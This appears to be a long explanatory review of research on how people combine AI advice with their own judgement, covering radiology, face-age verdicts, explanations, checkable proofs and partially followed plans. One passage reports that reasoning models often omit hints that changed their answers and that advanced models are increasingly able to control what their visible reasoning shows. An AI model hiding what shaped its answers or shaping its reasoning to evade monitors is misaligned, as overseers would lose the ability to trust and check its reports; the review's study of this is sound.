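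The AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse because they overlooked that its prediction and their own opinion came from the same X-ray, a mistake called correlation neglect. The formula fitted the data much better when it included this mistake than when it had radiologists allow for the overlap. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight can't explain the harm, because Agarwal and colleagues prove that a user who does this while giving her own evidence full weight always does at least as well as she would alone.

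Neglecting the overlap can lead a user to adjust an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose an abnormality occurs in 20% of patients. A radiologist puts the chance at 70% from an X-ray, and the AI then gives 40%. Because 40% is twice the usual rate, she treats it as further support and raises her estimate to about 73%. But the AI's prediction is based partly on the same suspicious shadow, and when an image looks this bad to a radiologist, the AI may usually give 60% or more. A prediction of 40% is then a reason to lower her estimate. Similarly, when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, although an ideal user would have lowered them.

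Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22.5% of readings, a radiologist who neglected the overlap would move in the wrong direction. In those readings, access to the AI increased the distance from the standard by 4.2 percentage points. In another 25.1%, the theory predicts a move in the right direction that doesn't overshoot, and the distance fell by 9.5 points. In the remaining 52.4%, where the theory makes no clear prediction, the distance rose by 3.2 points, so the average change across all readings was close to zero.

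The low weight radiologists gave the AI's predictions is also evidence about why people discount advice. In the group with gaps of two weeks or more, radiologists had not just given their own estimate when they saw the AI's prediction, so reluctance to move from a stated estimate is an unlikely explanation. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference. Yaniv and Kleinberger's account fits better, since the radiologists could see the shadow on the X-ray but not what had led the AI to its probability. Overconfidence also fits better, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

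These weights are averages. About 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI, and neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones. Agarwal and colleagues preregistered the main comparisons but not the analysis of weights.

Because the radiologists combined the two sources badly, the best policy would seldom have them do so. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For one common abnormality, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. A radiologist who combined the two sources ideally would see the prediction in every case she handled. The calculation treats one abnormality at a time and assumes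 that radiologists would read their assigned cases as before. They might read them differently if they knew that these were the hard cases the AI had not decided.

### Advice from an unknown algorithm

The radiologists received probabilities and a briefing on the AI's record, but many users get only a verdict, such as a warning that a payment looks fraudulent. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*. ("DGP" stands for data-generating process, here the process that produces the advice.) They showed 377 US residents 160 photographs of faces each. For each face, participants gave the probability that the person was over 21. An "AI Assistant" then gave either the verdict "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their answer.

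If a probability above 50% counts as answering "over 21", participants were right 61.8% of the time before the advice and 66.2% after it. The AI was right 76.3% of the time and was more accurate than 98.4% of participants had been alone. Participants therefore gained 4.4 of the 14.5 percentage points they could have gained by copying the AI.

People did not change their answer in 78.6% of cases. The average movement towards the advice was 7 percentage points across all cases, but about 33 points when they did change their answer. An average weight of 0.3 in a judge-adviser experiment could likewise come from people who usually ignore the adviser but sometimes move a long way towards the advice.

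Participants changed their estimates when the AI's advice contradicted them. When they were at least 90% sure and the AI agreed, their estimates barely changed. When they were nearly certain that someone was under 21 and the AI disagreed, their average probability for "over 21" rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. When they had leaned only slightly away from the AI's answer, their estimates shifted by about 8 percentage points.

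The AI said "over 21" for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who were not. If its verdict were independent of what participants had seen in the photograph, then by Bayes' rule an "over 21" verdict should have moved someone at 2.5% only to about 7%, and someone at 45% to about 69%. By this measure, participants moved too far when they were sure and not nearly far enough when they were unsure. The large movements may still have been sensible, because people who were right only 62% of the time had little reason to be so sure.

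Kovach and colleagues found that two simpler rules described these answers better than the formula from the radiology study. One, the contraction rule, was proposed by Ke, Wu and Zhao (2022) in *Learning from a Black Box* for people who do not know how a recommendation is produced. The user replaces the recommendation with a typical belief that fits it, then averages that belief with her own, using a fixed weight for each recommendation. In the best fit, "over 21" became a probability of 85%, with a weight of 0.30, and "under 21" became 14%, with a weight of 0.23. The rule is close to naive advice weighting and describes the averages well, but it does not describe the many answers that stayed exactly the same.

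Under the other rule, a user keeps her belief if it agrees with the verdict. If it disagrees, she moves part of the way to 50%. The best estimate was 56% of the way, so someone at 10% who hears "over 21" would move to about 32%. Nobody who followed this rule exactly would ever change sides. Some participants clearly did, because their accuracy rose, so this rule too describes average behaviour better than individual behaviour.

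Kovach and colleagues also told a random half of the participants how accurate the AI was, both overall and for each age group, and repeated the age-group rates with every recommendation. This changed almost nothing about how people used the advice or how accurate their final answers were. When asked afterwards how often the AI had been right, those who had been told 76% said 68% on average, about the same as those who had been told nothing. If people discounted opaque advice mainly because they could not tell how reliable it was, telling them should have changed their behaviour more.

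### Why experience may not correct the weight

A user might learn how much weight to give a model's advice by working with it long enough to see how its advice turns out. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people did somewhat better where they received feedback. Outside experiments, the feedback a user gets often depends on what they decide. A bail judge, for example, can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the defendant is released.

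*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) sets out the biopsy theory that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe. A doctor does not know whether a machine is better or worse than she is at judging who needs a biopsy. She makes the best choice she can for each patient, but she revises her belief about the machine only when a biopsy shows whether it was right. So she may go on overruling a better machine forever.

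In an example that satisfies the theory's conditions, 10 of every 100 patients have the disease, and the doctor orders a biopsy whenever she thinks the chance of disease is at least 10%. She detects 75% of the sick patients and wrongly suspects 20% of the healthy ones. A better machine would flag 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy, and a worse one would flag 60% of the sick and 30% of the healthy.

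Suppose the machine is the better kind, and the doctor starts by trusting it. It flags 9 of the 10 sick patients and 9 of the 90 healthy ones. She orders 18 biopsies, of which 9 confirm the flag and 9 show a false alarm. She judges the machine only by these results and ignores the 82 patients it cleared, though it was right about 81 of them. Each correct flag is 1.5 times as likely from a better machine as from a worse one, but each false alarm is 3 times as likely from a worse one. After 100 patients, her odds that the machine is the better kind have therefore fallen by a factor of 2⁹, or 512.

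She then stops trusting the machine and follows her own judgement. She orders biopsies for the 25 or 26 patients in every 100 who she herself suspects have the condition, many of whom the machine has cleared. The biopsies show that it was right about roughly 23 of them, so she begins to trust and follow it again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends when the condition is rare enough, which in this example means affecting fewer than about 23% of patients. When the condition is common enough, the doctor may make the opposite error and become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better than she is.

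The doctor chooses rationally for each patient, but when she judges the machine she ignores the evidence from patients it clears. A better machine flags 18 patients in 100 and a worse one would flag 33, so each cleared patient is slight evidence that the machine is the better kind. Counting the 82 cleared patients would more than make up for the 9 false alarms. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who learns from these unverified cases discovers the truth about the machine, as does one who sees the outcome for every patient. A hospital could therefore help by following up some patients who had no biopsy. More simply, it could tell doctors how the machine performs on all patients, but this would help only if they used the information, and the participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment mostly did not.

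In one version of the theory, the doctor gives extra weight to the machine's mistakes, as Dietvorst and his colleagues observed people doing. If the extra weight is large enough, she stops wavering and becomes certain that the better machine is the worse one. Algorithm aversion can therefore lead a doctor to overrule a good machine for years, but she may also do so without it. The theory has not been tested on doctors' records, and it assumes that the machine stays the same. A user whose model changes every few months has even less chance to learn how good it is.

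### One wrong belief about the data

De Véricourt and Gurkan's doctor would do well if she learned correctly from the evidence. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who does learn correctly, applying Bayes' rule without error, but can still do worse with a model than without one. The model in the paper's simulations predicts how a patient will fare, based on past patients, rather than recommending a treatment, so the doctor has to work out what the prediction means for her choice.

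To use a model's prediction that a cancer patient has two months to live, a doctor needs some belief about how earlier doctors treated the patients in the model's data. If those patients received very little treatment, a strong treatment might prolong this patient's life. If they received the strongest treatment available, more of it will probably only add to this patient's suffering.

In the simulations, a doctor chooses between 10 and 20 units of a drug and gives the higher dose if she expects it to add more than 5 months of life. Each unit really adds 1 month, so 20 units is the right choice. Suppose a patient would live 4 months without treatment. Similar patients in the past received 12 units on average and lived 16 months, so the model predicts 16.

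Suppose the doctor has the right idea of the drug's effect but is sure that the past patients received 30 units. She now has to explain why they gained only 12 months from 30 units, and she concludes that each unit adds 0.4 months. Ten more units would then add only 4 months, so she gives the lower dose, and the patient loses 10 months of life. Without the model, she would have given the higher dose. (The simulated doctors are less sure of their beliefs, but they go wrong in the same way.)

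A mistake about the drug itself has the opposite result. If the doctor underestimates the drug but knows that past patients received 12 units, she can work out from the prediction of 16 months that each unit adds a month, and she corrects her mistake. Nyberg and colleagues found this pattern across their simulations. Doctors whose other beliefs were accurate learned the drug's true effect from the model and made better choices, but doctors who were wrong enough about past treatment alone made worse ones. When the prediction model was badly specified, a moderately wrong belief about what the past patients were like could also lead to worse choices.

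These simple simulations assume that all relationships are linear and that each doctor sees one prediction. Real doctors are not perfect Bayesians, and many would not change their opinion of a drug because of one forecast. But the doctor in the example reasons correctly, so neither more careful thought nor a more accurate prediction would save her patient. She needs to know what dose the past patients received. The model's developer could tell her that even if nobody can explain how the model made its prediction.

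## What explanations and checkable answers change

The doctor who was wrong about past doses needed one fact about the model's data. Most explanations instead give reasons for a particular answer. An explanation helps a user tell good advice from bad only if it raises her acceptance of right advice more than her acceptance of wrong advice. If it raises both equally, it only makes the model more persuasive.

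### Who can gain from an explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, start with an ideal Bayesian user who has all the data the model used. Let X be those data, Ŷ the model's answer and Z the explanation, and let R be the best average result that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. Then

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ) = R(X).

The model computes its answer from the data, and the explanation depends only on the data and the answer. If the ideal user has the same data, she already gets everything useful from it, so neither the answer nor the explanation adds anything. If the model has data that she lacks, its answer and explanation may contain facts that are new to her. Anyone who shows explanations to people who already have the data is therefore assuming that they use it imperfectly.

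Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect user who can gain from explanations. A *misinformed* user misses some of the information in the data. Someone who skims a long product review might miss a damning last sentence, and a highlight would help her find it. A *misoptimizing* user has accurate beliefs but does not always act on them, perhaps because she is short of time. She can compare the reasons in the explanation with what she knows about the subject, estimate how likely the model is to be right, and rely on it more when that chance is high.

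Both of these users must already have some relevant knowledge. An *uninformed* user does not know how the data relate to the truth or how often the model's answers are right. Suppose a patient reads that a model diagnosed pneumonia because of a hazy area in the lower left lung. If she does not know what hazy areas mean or how reliable the model is, the explanation gives her no grounds for accepting or rejecting the diagnosis. It would help her to know that such diagnoses are right 90% of the time, because that bears directly on whether this one is correct.

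This analysis assumes that people change their minds only when they have evidence they can assess, but an explanation may also sway people who cannot assess it.

### Experiments with explanations

Most of the early experiments in which explanations seemed to help used models much more accurate than the participants. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 51% alone and 75% with a model's help, but the model alone scored 87%. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, therefore chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They had 1,626 online workers judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test.

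Some participants worked alone. Others saw the model's answer and confidence, and some of these also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted the most influential words or phrases in the reviews and gave a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the model alone scored 84%. People who saw the answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights explaining the model's answer scored 88%. Every form of assistance produced complementarity in all three tasks, but no form of explanation detectably improved on showing only the answer and confidence.

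On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations helped even when the model was wrong, possibly because most people could see those mistakes themselves. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants given the best explanations, which were written by a person, found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

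Guo and colleagues later reanalysed these review experiments and one of the experiments on fake hotel reviews. For the beer and book reviews, the effect of explanations on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 percentage points. People already judged these reviews well, and the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what their unaided answers already reflected. For the fake hotel reviews, highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while highlighting random words raised it by 7 (3 to 10).

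Random highlights contain no information about whether a review is fake. They may have made the model's verdict look better supported, and people who were barely more accurate than chance gained by following a model that was right 87% of the time. An experiment can therefore make a useless explanation look valuable when the model is much more accurate than the participants. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, where about half the results came from experiments with explanations, explanations did not significantly improve decisions.

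In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the November 2026 study mentioned earlier, 240 people with experience buying or assessing used cars each judged whether the prices in 16 listings were reasonable. All saw an overall verdict from GPT-5.1. Half also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the car's specifications. Half of each group received written explanations. The overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed, so their agreement was not evidence that it was correct.

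| What the interface added | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
| Separate verdicts, when they agreed | 70.8% → 80.0% | 37.5% → 25.0% |
| Separate verdicts, when they disagreed | 68.8% → 69.4% | 46.2% → 46.7% |

Participants treated agreement between the verdicts as confirmation, though both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. This resembles correlation neglect. Disagreement barely affected them. Participants received no feedback, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to heed disagreement in a system where it does predict errors.

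The written explanations helped slightly, though the evidence for an overall gain is borderline (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test). People accepted correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. Accuracy rose from 61.8% when people saw only the overall verdict to 66.9% when they saw everything, which is still below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model.

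### When reasons lead people to override

Seeing how a model works can also make people follow it less. In *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance*, DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) studied employees at a fashion company who decided how many of each product to send to each store. The company was Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade, according to Brown in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. For half of the decisions, employees received recommendations from a simple rule, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

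The employees overruled the simple rule more often. DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 people at the company and concluded that one cause was "overconfident troubleshooting". When the rule recommended a surprising figure, employees could see how it had been calculated, made up a story about why it was wrong and changed it. Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, overruling the simple rule led to more empty shelves and lower sales.

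The study does not isolate the effect of seeing the reasoning, because the two algorithms also used different data. The employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, and DeStefano and colleagues think this made them more willing to accept its recommendations. A company might get the same benefit by involving its staff in building a model they can understand.

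*Attribution and Persuasion: The Paradox of Interpretable AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory that even a perfectly rational user may follow an opaque model more often than an interpretable one. It distinguishes disagreements in which the model has detected something the user missed (*attention differences*) from those in which both have the same facts but interpret them differently (*comprehension differences*).

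In this theory, a scan has two places where a mark can appear. A mark means disease in one place and is harmless in the other, but nobody is sure which place is which. The doctor and the model each miss some marks but never report one that isn't there. Each may also be wrong about which place indicates disease.

For example, suppose that 25% of patients have the disease and, independently, 25% have a harmless mark. The doctor notices 80% of marks and the model detects 90%. The doctor correctly identifies which place on the scan matters 85% of the time, and the model 80%. She sees a mark only on the right of a scan, believes that the left is the place that matters, and concludes that the patient is healthy. The model classifies the patient as ill.

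If she can see the model's reasons, she may learn that it detected a mark on the left. With marks in both places, the patient must be ill, so she changes her mind. Or she may learn that the model detected nothing on the left and treats the mark on the right as the one that matters. Because she is better than the model at judging which mark matters, she puts the chance of disease at 42% and keeps her diagnosis.

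If the model gives only its verdict, she can't tell whether she missed a mark (an 18% chance) or they merely interpret the same mark differently (an 82% chance). The chance of disease is therefore 0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 42%, or about 52%, so she switches to the model's answer every time this happens. If the model gave its reasons, she would switch only 18% of the time.

She still makes better decisions when she sees the reasons. In these disagreements, she is right about 66% of the time with them and 52% without them. Li and colleagues accept that hiding reasons generally lowers accuracy for a user who cares only about being right.

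The result can reverse if a doctor also cares about looking competent. Suppose the best doctors always know which place matters, and an employer can see why each doctor disagreed with the model. The best doctors stick to their own view in a comprehension difference, so weaker doctors do the same to avoid looking weak, even if the model's judgment is better than theirs. When the model's reasons are hidden, even the best doctors sometimes follow it, so weaker doctors can follow it without looking weak. Overall accuracy then rises if enough doctors are weak. Letting doctors consult the model in private can also help.

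The theory depends on which kinds of mistakes people and models make. If both sometimes reported marks that were not there but never missed a real one, hiding the model's reasons would make it less persuasive. The results from Tapestry are consistent with the theory, but they are not evidence that employees there were protecting their reputations.

Other information can make people override a tool less often. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, studied managers at the clothing retailer Zara who received recommended prices for clearance sales. IESE Business School reports that most managers were more likely to depart from the recommendations when they had too many to check. When Zara gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, without making the tool's reasoning easier to understand, those who had overridden the tool most began to follow it more.

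### The written reasoning of language models

Language models can give fluent reasons for almost any conclusion, and people care about those reasons separately from the conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people, then gave them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to every dilemma, and participants chose which one they would want to ask about a similar decision.

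In 40% of cases, participants chose the adviser that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. They chose the adviser that matched both their values and the favoured decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only the decision 29% of the time. This preference disappeared when they chose advisers for new tasks. They wanted no AI adviser in 12% of choices when they would only consult it, and in 38% when it would act for them.

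The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study does not measure whether people chose good advice. GPT-5.5 wrote replies that used each of two competing values to defend each decision. Someone who cares about friendship could be given an argument based on friendship for going to the party and another for staying home. If a model can use a person's own values to argue for either decision, the person's agreement with its argument is weak evidence that its conclusion is right.

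The reasons may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In the clinical tests described earlier, models often cited medical terms that had not affected their diagnoses. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) found a similar problem in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints to some questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the other cases, a user who read the reasoning would have seen an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint that had prompted it.

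Those models are now old, but newer ones have not solved the problem. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute is concerned with overseeing AI systems, and it thinks other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning for that purpose. The change also affects ordinary users, because if a model solves a problem without writing anything down, any explanation it gives afterwards is new text rather than a record of how it found the answer.

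### Answers that users can check

A user who can check a model's answer does not need to know how the model found it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this ability to check separates the explanations that produce complementarity from those that do not. Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the model's answer. It did in five, and all five showed complementarity. Only three of the other 24 did, and people in those three experiments also achieved complementarity when they saw just the model's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld classified experiments whose results were already known, so the pattern is less convincing than a successful prediction would be.

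One of the five experiments used mazes. Suppose a model's answer is that a maze has a route to the exit. Without an explanation, a person would have to solve the maze to check this. If the model highlights a route, she only has to follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works however the model found the route. She can also benefit from a model that is less accurate than she is, because she can reject its bad routes and keep its good ones.

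This check can only confirm that the maze has a way out. If the highlighted route runs into a wall, another route may still exist, so no single path can prove the model right when it answers that there is no way out.

A user who can check every answer easily and completely can also catch mistakes that she and the model share, which she cannot do by choosing between their answers. In the example of the hundred yes-or-no cases, checking this way could let her score more than 95.

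Many important decisions do not allow such checks. A bail judge can read that a model relied heavily on a defendant's age and earlier arrests, but she cannot use this to check whether the defendant will return to court. Similarly, the words a model highlights in a review do not prove that the review is fake. A quotation from a trusted reference book, by contrast, can settle a factual question even for a user who knew nothing about the subject.

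Guo and colleagues dispute that explanations must let people verify answers in order to help. A general summary of a model's accuracy does not verify any particular answer, but it can help a user decide when to trust her own knowledge instead. For example, a radiologist who learns that a model often fails on blurred images can rely on her own reading of those. This is a good objection to the claim that explanations cannot help at all unless they let people verify answers, but Fok and Weld's claim is mainly about complementarity. Participants in Kovach and colleagues' experiment also barely used the accuracy figures they received.

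Li and colleagues' distinction helps show which parts of an explanation a user can check. If a model points to a fracture that a doctor overlooked, she can look again and often confirm it. But if she has already noticed a shadow that the model classifies as cancer, looking again may not settle whether the model is right. A hospital could therefore ask for explanations that direct doctors to particular facts, and give less weight to the model's account of why those facts matter.

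Mathematics allows much stronger checks. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. The number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows no faster than a fixed power of the table's size. The new proofs show that this is not true of the permanent. That month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs come with versions for Lean, the proof-checking language also used for the Riemann hypothesis.

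A mathematician can therefore rely on the theorem without following the argument or trusting the companies and models that produced it. She still has to trust Lean, but many unrelated proofs depend on the same small core program, so people have had many chances to find faults in it. Lean can also list the axioms a proof uses, which makes an extra assumption hard to hide.

A person still has to check that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Suppose the Lean definition of a calculation accidentally allowed each intermediate result to be used only once. Calculating the permanent would then be harder than in the real problem, so a proof that it takes too many steps would establish less. Lean would still accept the proof, because it doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. To find the mistake, a specialist would have to read the definitions and the final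 statement, which are usually far shorter than the proof. Someone outside the field probably couldn't do this, so she would have to rely on specialists.

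## Following only some of the model's steps

A user who follows a model at some steps of a plan and her own judgement at others can do worse than she would have done without the model, even if every recommendation belongs to an excellent plan. Unlike a proof that has passed a check, which stays correct whatever the mathematician does later, a step in a plan may be good only if the right steps follow it. A chess sacrifice, for example, can lose the game if the player doesn't find the right continuation.

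When cases are separate, even a user who accepts a better model's advice at random does no worse, on average, than she would alone. But when steps form a sequence, missing one can waste the steps before it. If a plan requires all ten of its steps, and the user has a 90% chance of following each one, it has only about a 35% chance of success.

### Mixing two good plans

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (*Management Science*, 2026) analyse partial adoption with a *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions. At every step, the world is in one of several *states*. The user chooses an action, which determines the next state or the probability of each possible one, and she receives a reward. Later rewards count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.5, a reward loses half its value for each step of delay. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards.

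A *policy* specifies an action for every state, including states that someone following the policy would never reach. In this theory, the user's own policy is her old habits, and the model recommends a different one. At each step, she follows the model with probability θ, her adherence level, and otherwise follows her habits.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet illustrate the danger with a five-state example. They suggest that one state could represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing, and the medical labels here extend that suggestion to the whole example. A doctor gives a patient either a new drug or a familiar one, then chooses either a new follow-up treatment or the usual one. The patient recovers only if the follow-up matches the drug. The five states are the untreated patient, the patient on the new drug, the patient on the familiar drug, recovery and failure.

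Recovery is worth 1 at every step from then on, and failure is worth 0. The new drug is also worth 0.1 at the step when the patient takes it, perhaps because it has milder side effects. The doctor habitually uses the familiar drug and the usual follow-up. The model recommends the new drug and the new follow-up.

Recovery comes two steps after the start, so with a discount factor of 0.5 it is worth 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 and so on, or 0.50 in total. The extra benefit of the new drug comes one step after the start and is worth 0.05.

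| First step | Second step | Probability | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | θ² | 0.55 |
| Model | Habit | θ(1 − θ) | 0.05 |
| Habit | Model | (1 − θ)θ | 0 |
| Habit | Habit | (1 − θ)² | 0.50 |

Weighting each return by its probability gives the doctor's average return:

0.50 + θ(θ − 0.95).

She gets 0.50 by following only her own habits and 0.55 by following all of the model's advice. If she follows half of the advice, she gets 0.275, because half of her patients receive a drug and a follow-up that don't match. If she follows 90% of it, she still gets only 0.455. She gains from the model only if she follows more than 95% of its advice.

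The same doctor could toss a coin once for each patient and then follow either the model's plan or her habits throughout. She would follow the model just as often, but her average return would be 0.525, halfway between the two plans' returns. The loss therefore comes from switching between plans partway through a patient's treatment.

This example is unfavourable to partial adoption because the model's plan is only slightly better than the doctor's and a mismatch ruins the outcome. If the new drug were worth 1 instead of 0.1 at the step when the patient takes it, the doctor would gain by following any share of the advice above half.

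Part of the loss also comes from a flaw in the model's policy, which recommends the new follow-up even for patients on the familiar drug, whom it harms. This mistake doesn't matter under full adoption, because no patient is then on the familiar drug. Correcting it would change the doctor's return to 0.50 + 0.5θ(θ − 0.9). Following half of the advice would then give her 0.40, which is more than 0.275 but still less than her usual habits give her. The remaining loss comes from patients whom she starts on the new drug because the model recommends it and then treats in her usual way.

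### How bad it can get, and when it helps

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the possible loss has no upper limit. For any adherence level between 0% and 100%, exclusive, and any number M, there is a problem in which following the plan that would be best under full adoption at that level returns at least M less than the user's habits. The proof uses the same five states but lets later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the habits return 98.0 and full adoption returns 98.1, but an adherence level of 90% returns 80.5. A doctor who followed 99% of the advice would still do worse than she did before she had the model.

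In this example, the loss grows without limit because the total value of recovery does, but it is always less than half of what the habits return. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often real problems look like this.

A small change to the example reverses the result. Suppose the mismatched treatments work better than the matched ones and are worth 2 at every later step instead of 0. Following half of the advice now returns 0.775, compared with 0.50 for following the doctor's habits and 0.55 for full adoption. Partial adoption beats both at any adherence level above 5% and below 100%, so the doctor achieves complementarity without knowing which advice to follow.

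She is lucky, though, that neither plan was the best available. Always combining the new drug with the usual follow-up would return 1.05. If either plan were the best possible, no mixture could beat it, assuming the doctor's overrides contain no information about the particular patient. A doctor who departs from the plan because she has noticed an allergy could do better than the plan that is best for the average patient.

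### Advice for a user who won't follow all of it

If a designer knows a user's habits and adherence level θ, the model can recommend steps that suit both. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show how to calculate this advice by working backwards from the later steps. The value of each state is θ times the value of the recommended action plus (1 − θ) times the value of the habitual one, and the model recommends whichever action makes this total highest.

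In the medical example, recovery at the next step adds 1 to the value of being on either drug. A patient on the familiar drug will get the right follow-up whether the doctor follows her habits or the corrected advice, so that drug is worth 1. A patient on the new drug will get the right follow-up only if the doctor takes the model's advice, so that drug is worth 0.1 + θ. The model should therefore recommend the new drug only if the doctor's adherence level, θ, is above 90%. Below that, the best advice is to continue with the familiar drug, although the new one would be better for a doctor who followed every step.

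| Adherence level | Original advice | With corrected follow-up | Adjusted to the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.325 | 0.419 | 0.500 |
| 50% | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| 75% | 0.350 | 0.444 | 0.500 |
| 90% | 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 95% | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| 100% | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |

In this theory, adjusted advice never leaves a user worse off than her habits, because the model can always recommend those habits. The return also never falls as adherence rises, so it still makes sense to encourage people to follow the advice. A designer who knows only a range for the adherence level gets the best guaranteed result by planning for the lowest level in that range. The guarantee holds even if adherence varies from step to step, as long as it never drops below that level.

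If today's decision has no effect on the next case, the best recommendation is the same whether the user follows 10% of the advice or all of it.

Two simulations suggest that the harm from ignoring partial adoption depends heavily on the user's habits. In one, the owner of a deteriorating machine decides at each step whether to repair it. If he normally never makes repairs, advice that ignores partial adoption returns up to 13.34% less than advice adjusted for it, and the adjustment matters whenever he follows less than about 88% of the advice. If he normally repairs the machine once it breaks, the loss is at most 4.01%.

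The other simulation concerns a patient whose condition can improve or worsen. The best plan is a low dose of a drug in the two mildest conditions and a high dose in the three most serious ones. Unadjusted advice loses up to 6.52% for a doctor who habitually gives everyone a low dose, but almost nothing for one who gives everyone a high dose. The second doctor overtreats mild cases but already gives serious ones the right dose, so a missed recommendation seldom does lasting damage. All these losses are relative to adjusted advice, so they do not mean that the users would have been better off without a model.

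The theory is harder to apply in a hospital than on paper, because the designer has to estimate adherence from past decisions, and steps where the doctor would have done the same thing anyway give no evidence about it. Adherence may be lower when a patient is critically ill, or when the advice is far from what the doctor usually does. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend the theory to cover both cases, but each extension requires more data about the user.

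Users can also choose a plan similar to the model's instead of obeying it or returning to their habits. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) finds that advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also moved people towards plans close to the recommended one. When the advice was poor, these nearby plans were more likely to be good than plans further away. In a sequence of steps, however, a compromise between two plans might not suit the later steps of either.

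Evidence from practice is limited. Alibaba's warehouses changed the algorithm's recommended box sizes for orders where the recommendation had more than a 50% chance of being overruled. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced overrides by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. The result is encouraging for the general idea of adapting advice to what people will do with it, but it does not test the theory of sequences because each order is nearly a separate case.

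### The best move for a particular player

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers have records of millions of human games and engines that play far better than any person. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026) ask in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* which move a helper should suggest if the player will make the remaining moves herself.

Suppose a chess novice can play a sacrifice that wins against any defense if followed up correctly, but she would often make a mistake later and win only 40% of the time. A simpler move keeps a smaller advantage, but she would win 60% of the time after it. A chess engine recommends the sacrifice because it evaluates each move as if perfect play will follow. A helper who knows that she has to continue alone should recommend the simpler move.

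Let V be the player's expected result from a position if she makes every move herself, and let Q be her expected result if she plays the suggested move and then continues on her own. The gain from the suggestion is Q − V. Narayanan and colleagues show that a helper that can intervene only once in a game should do so at the position where the gain is largest, and should suggest the move with the highest Q. In practice the later positions aren't known, so the helper also has to estimate whether a larger gain is likely later.

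To estimate these values, the researchers trained a neural network on 256 million positions from human games on the website Lichess. The network predicts a player's next move and the game's result from the position and the player's rating, which measures playing strength. The researchers then compared suggesting the best move according to Stockfish, a leading chess engine, with suggesting a tailored move, which the network expected to give that player the best result.

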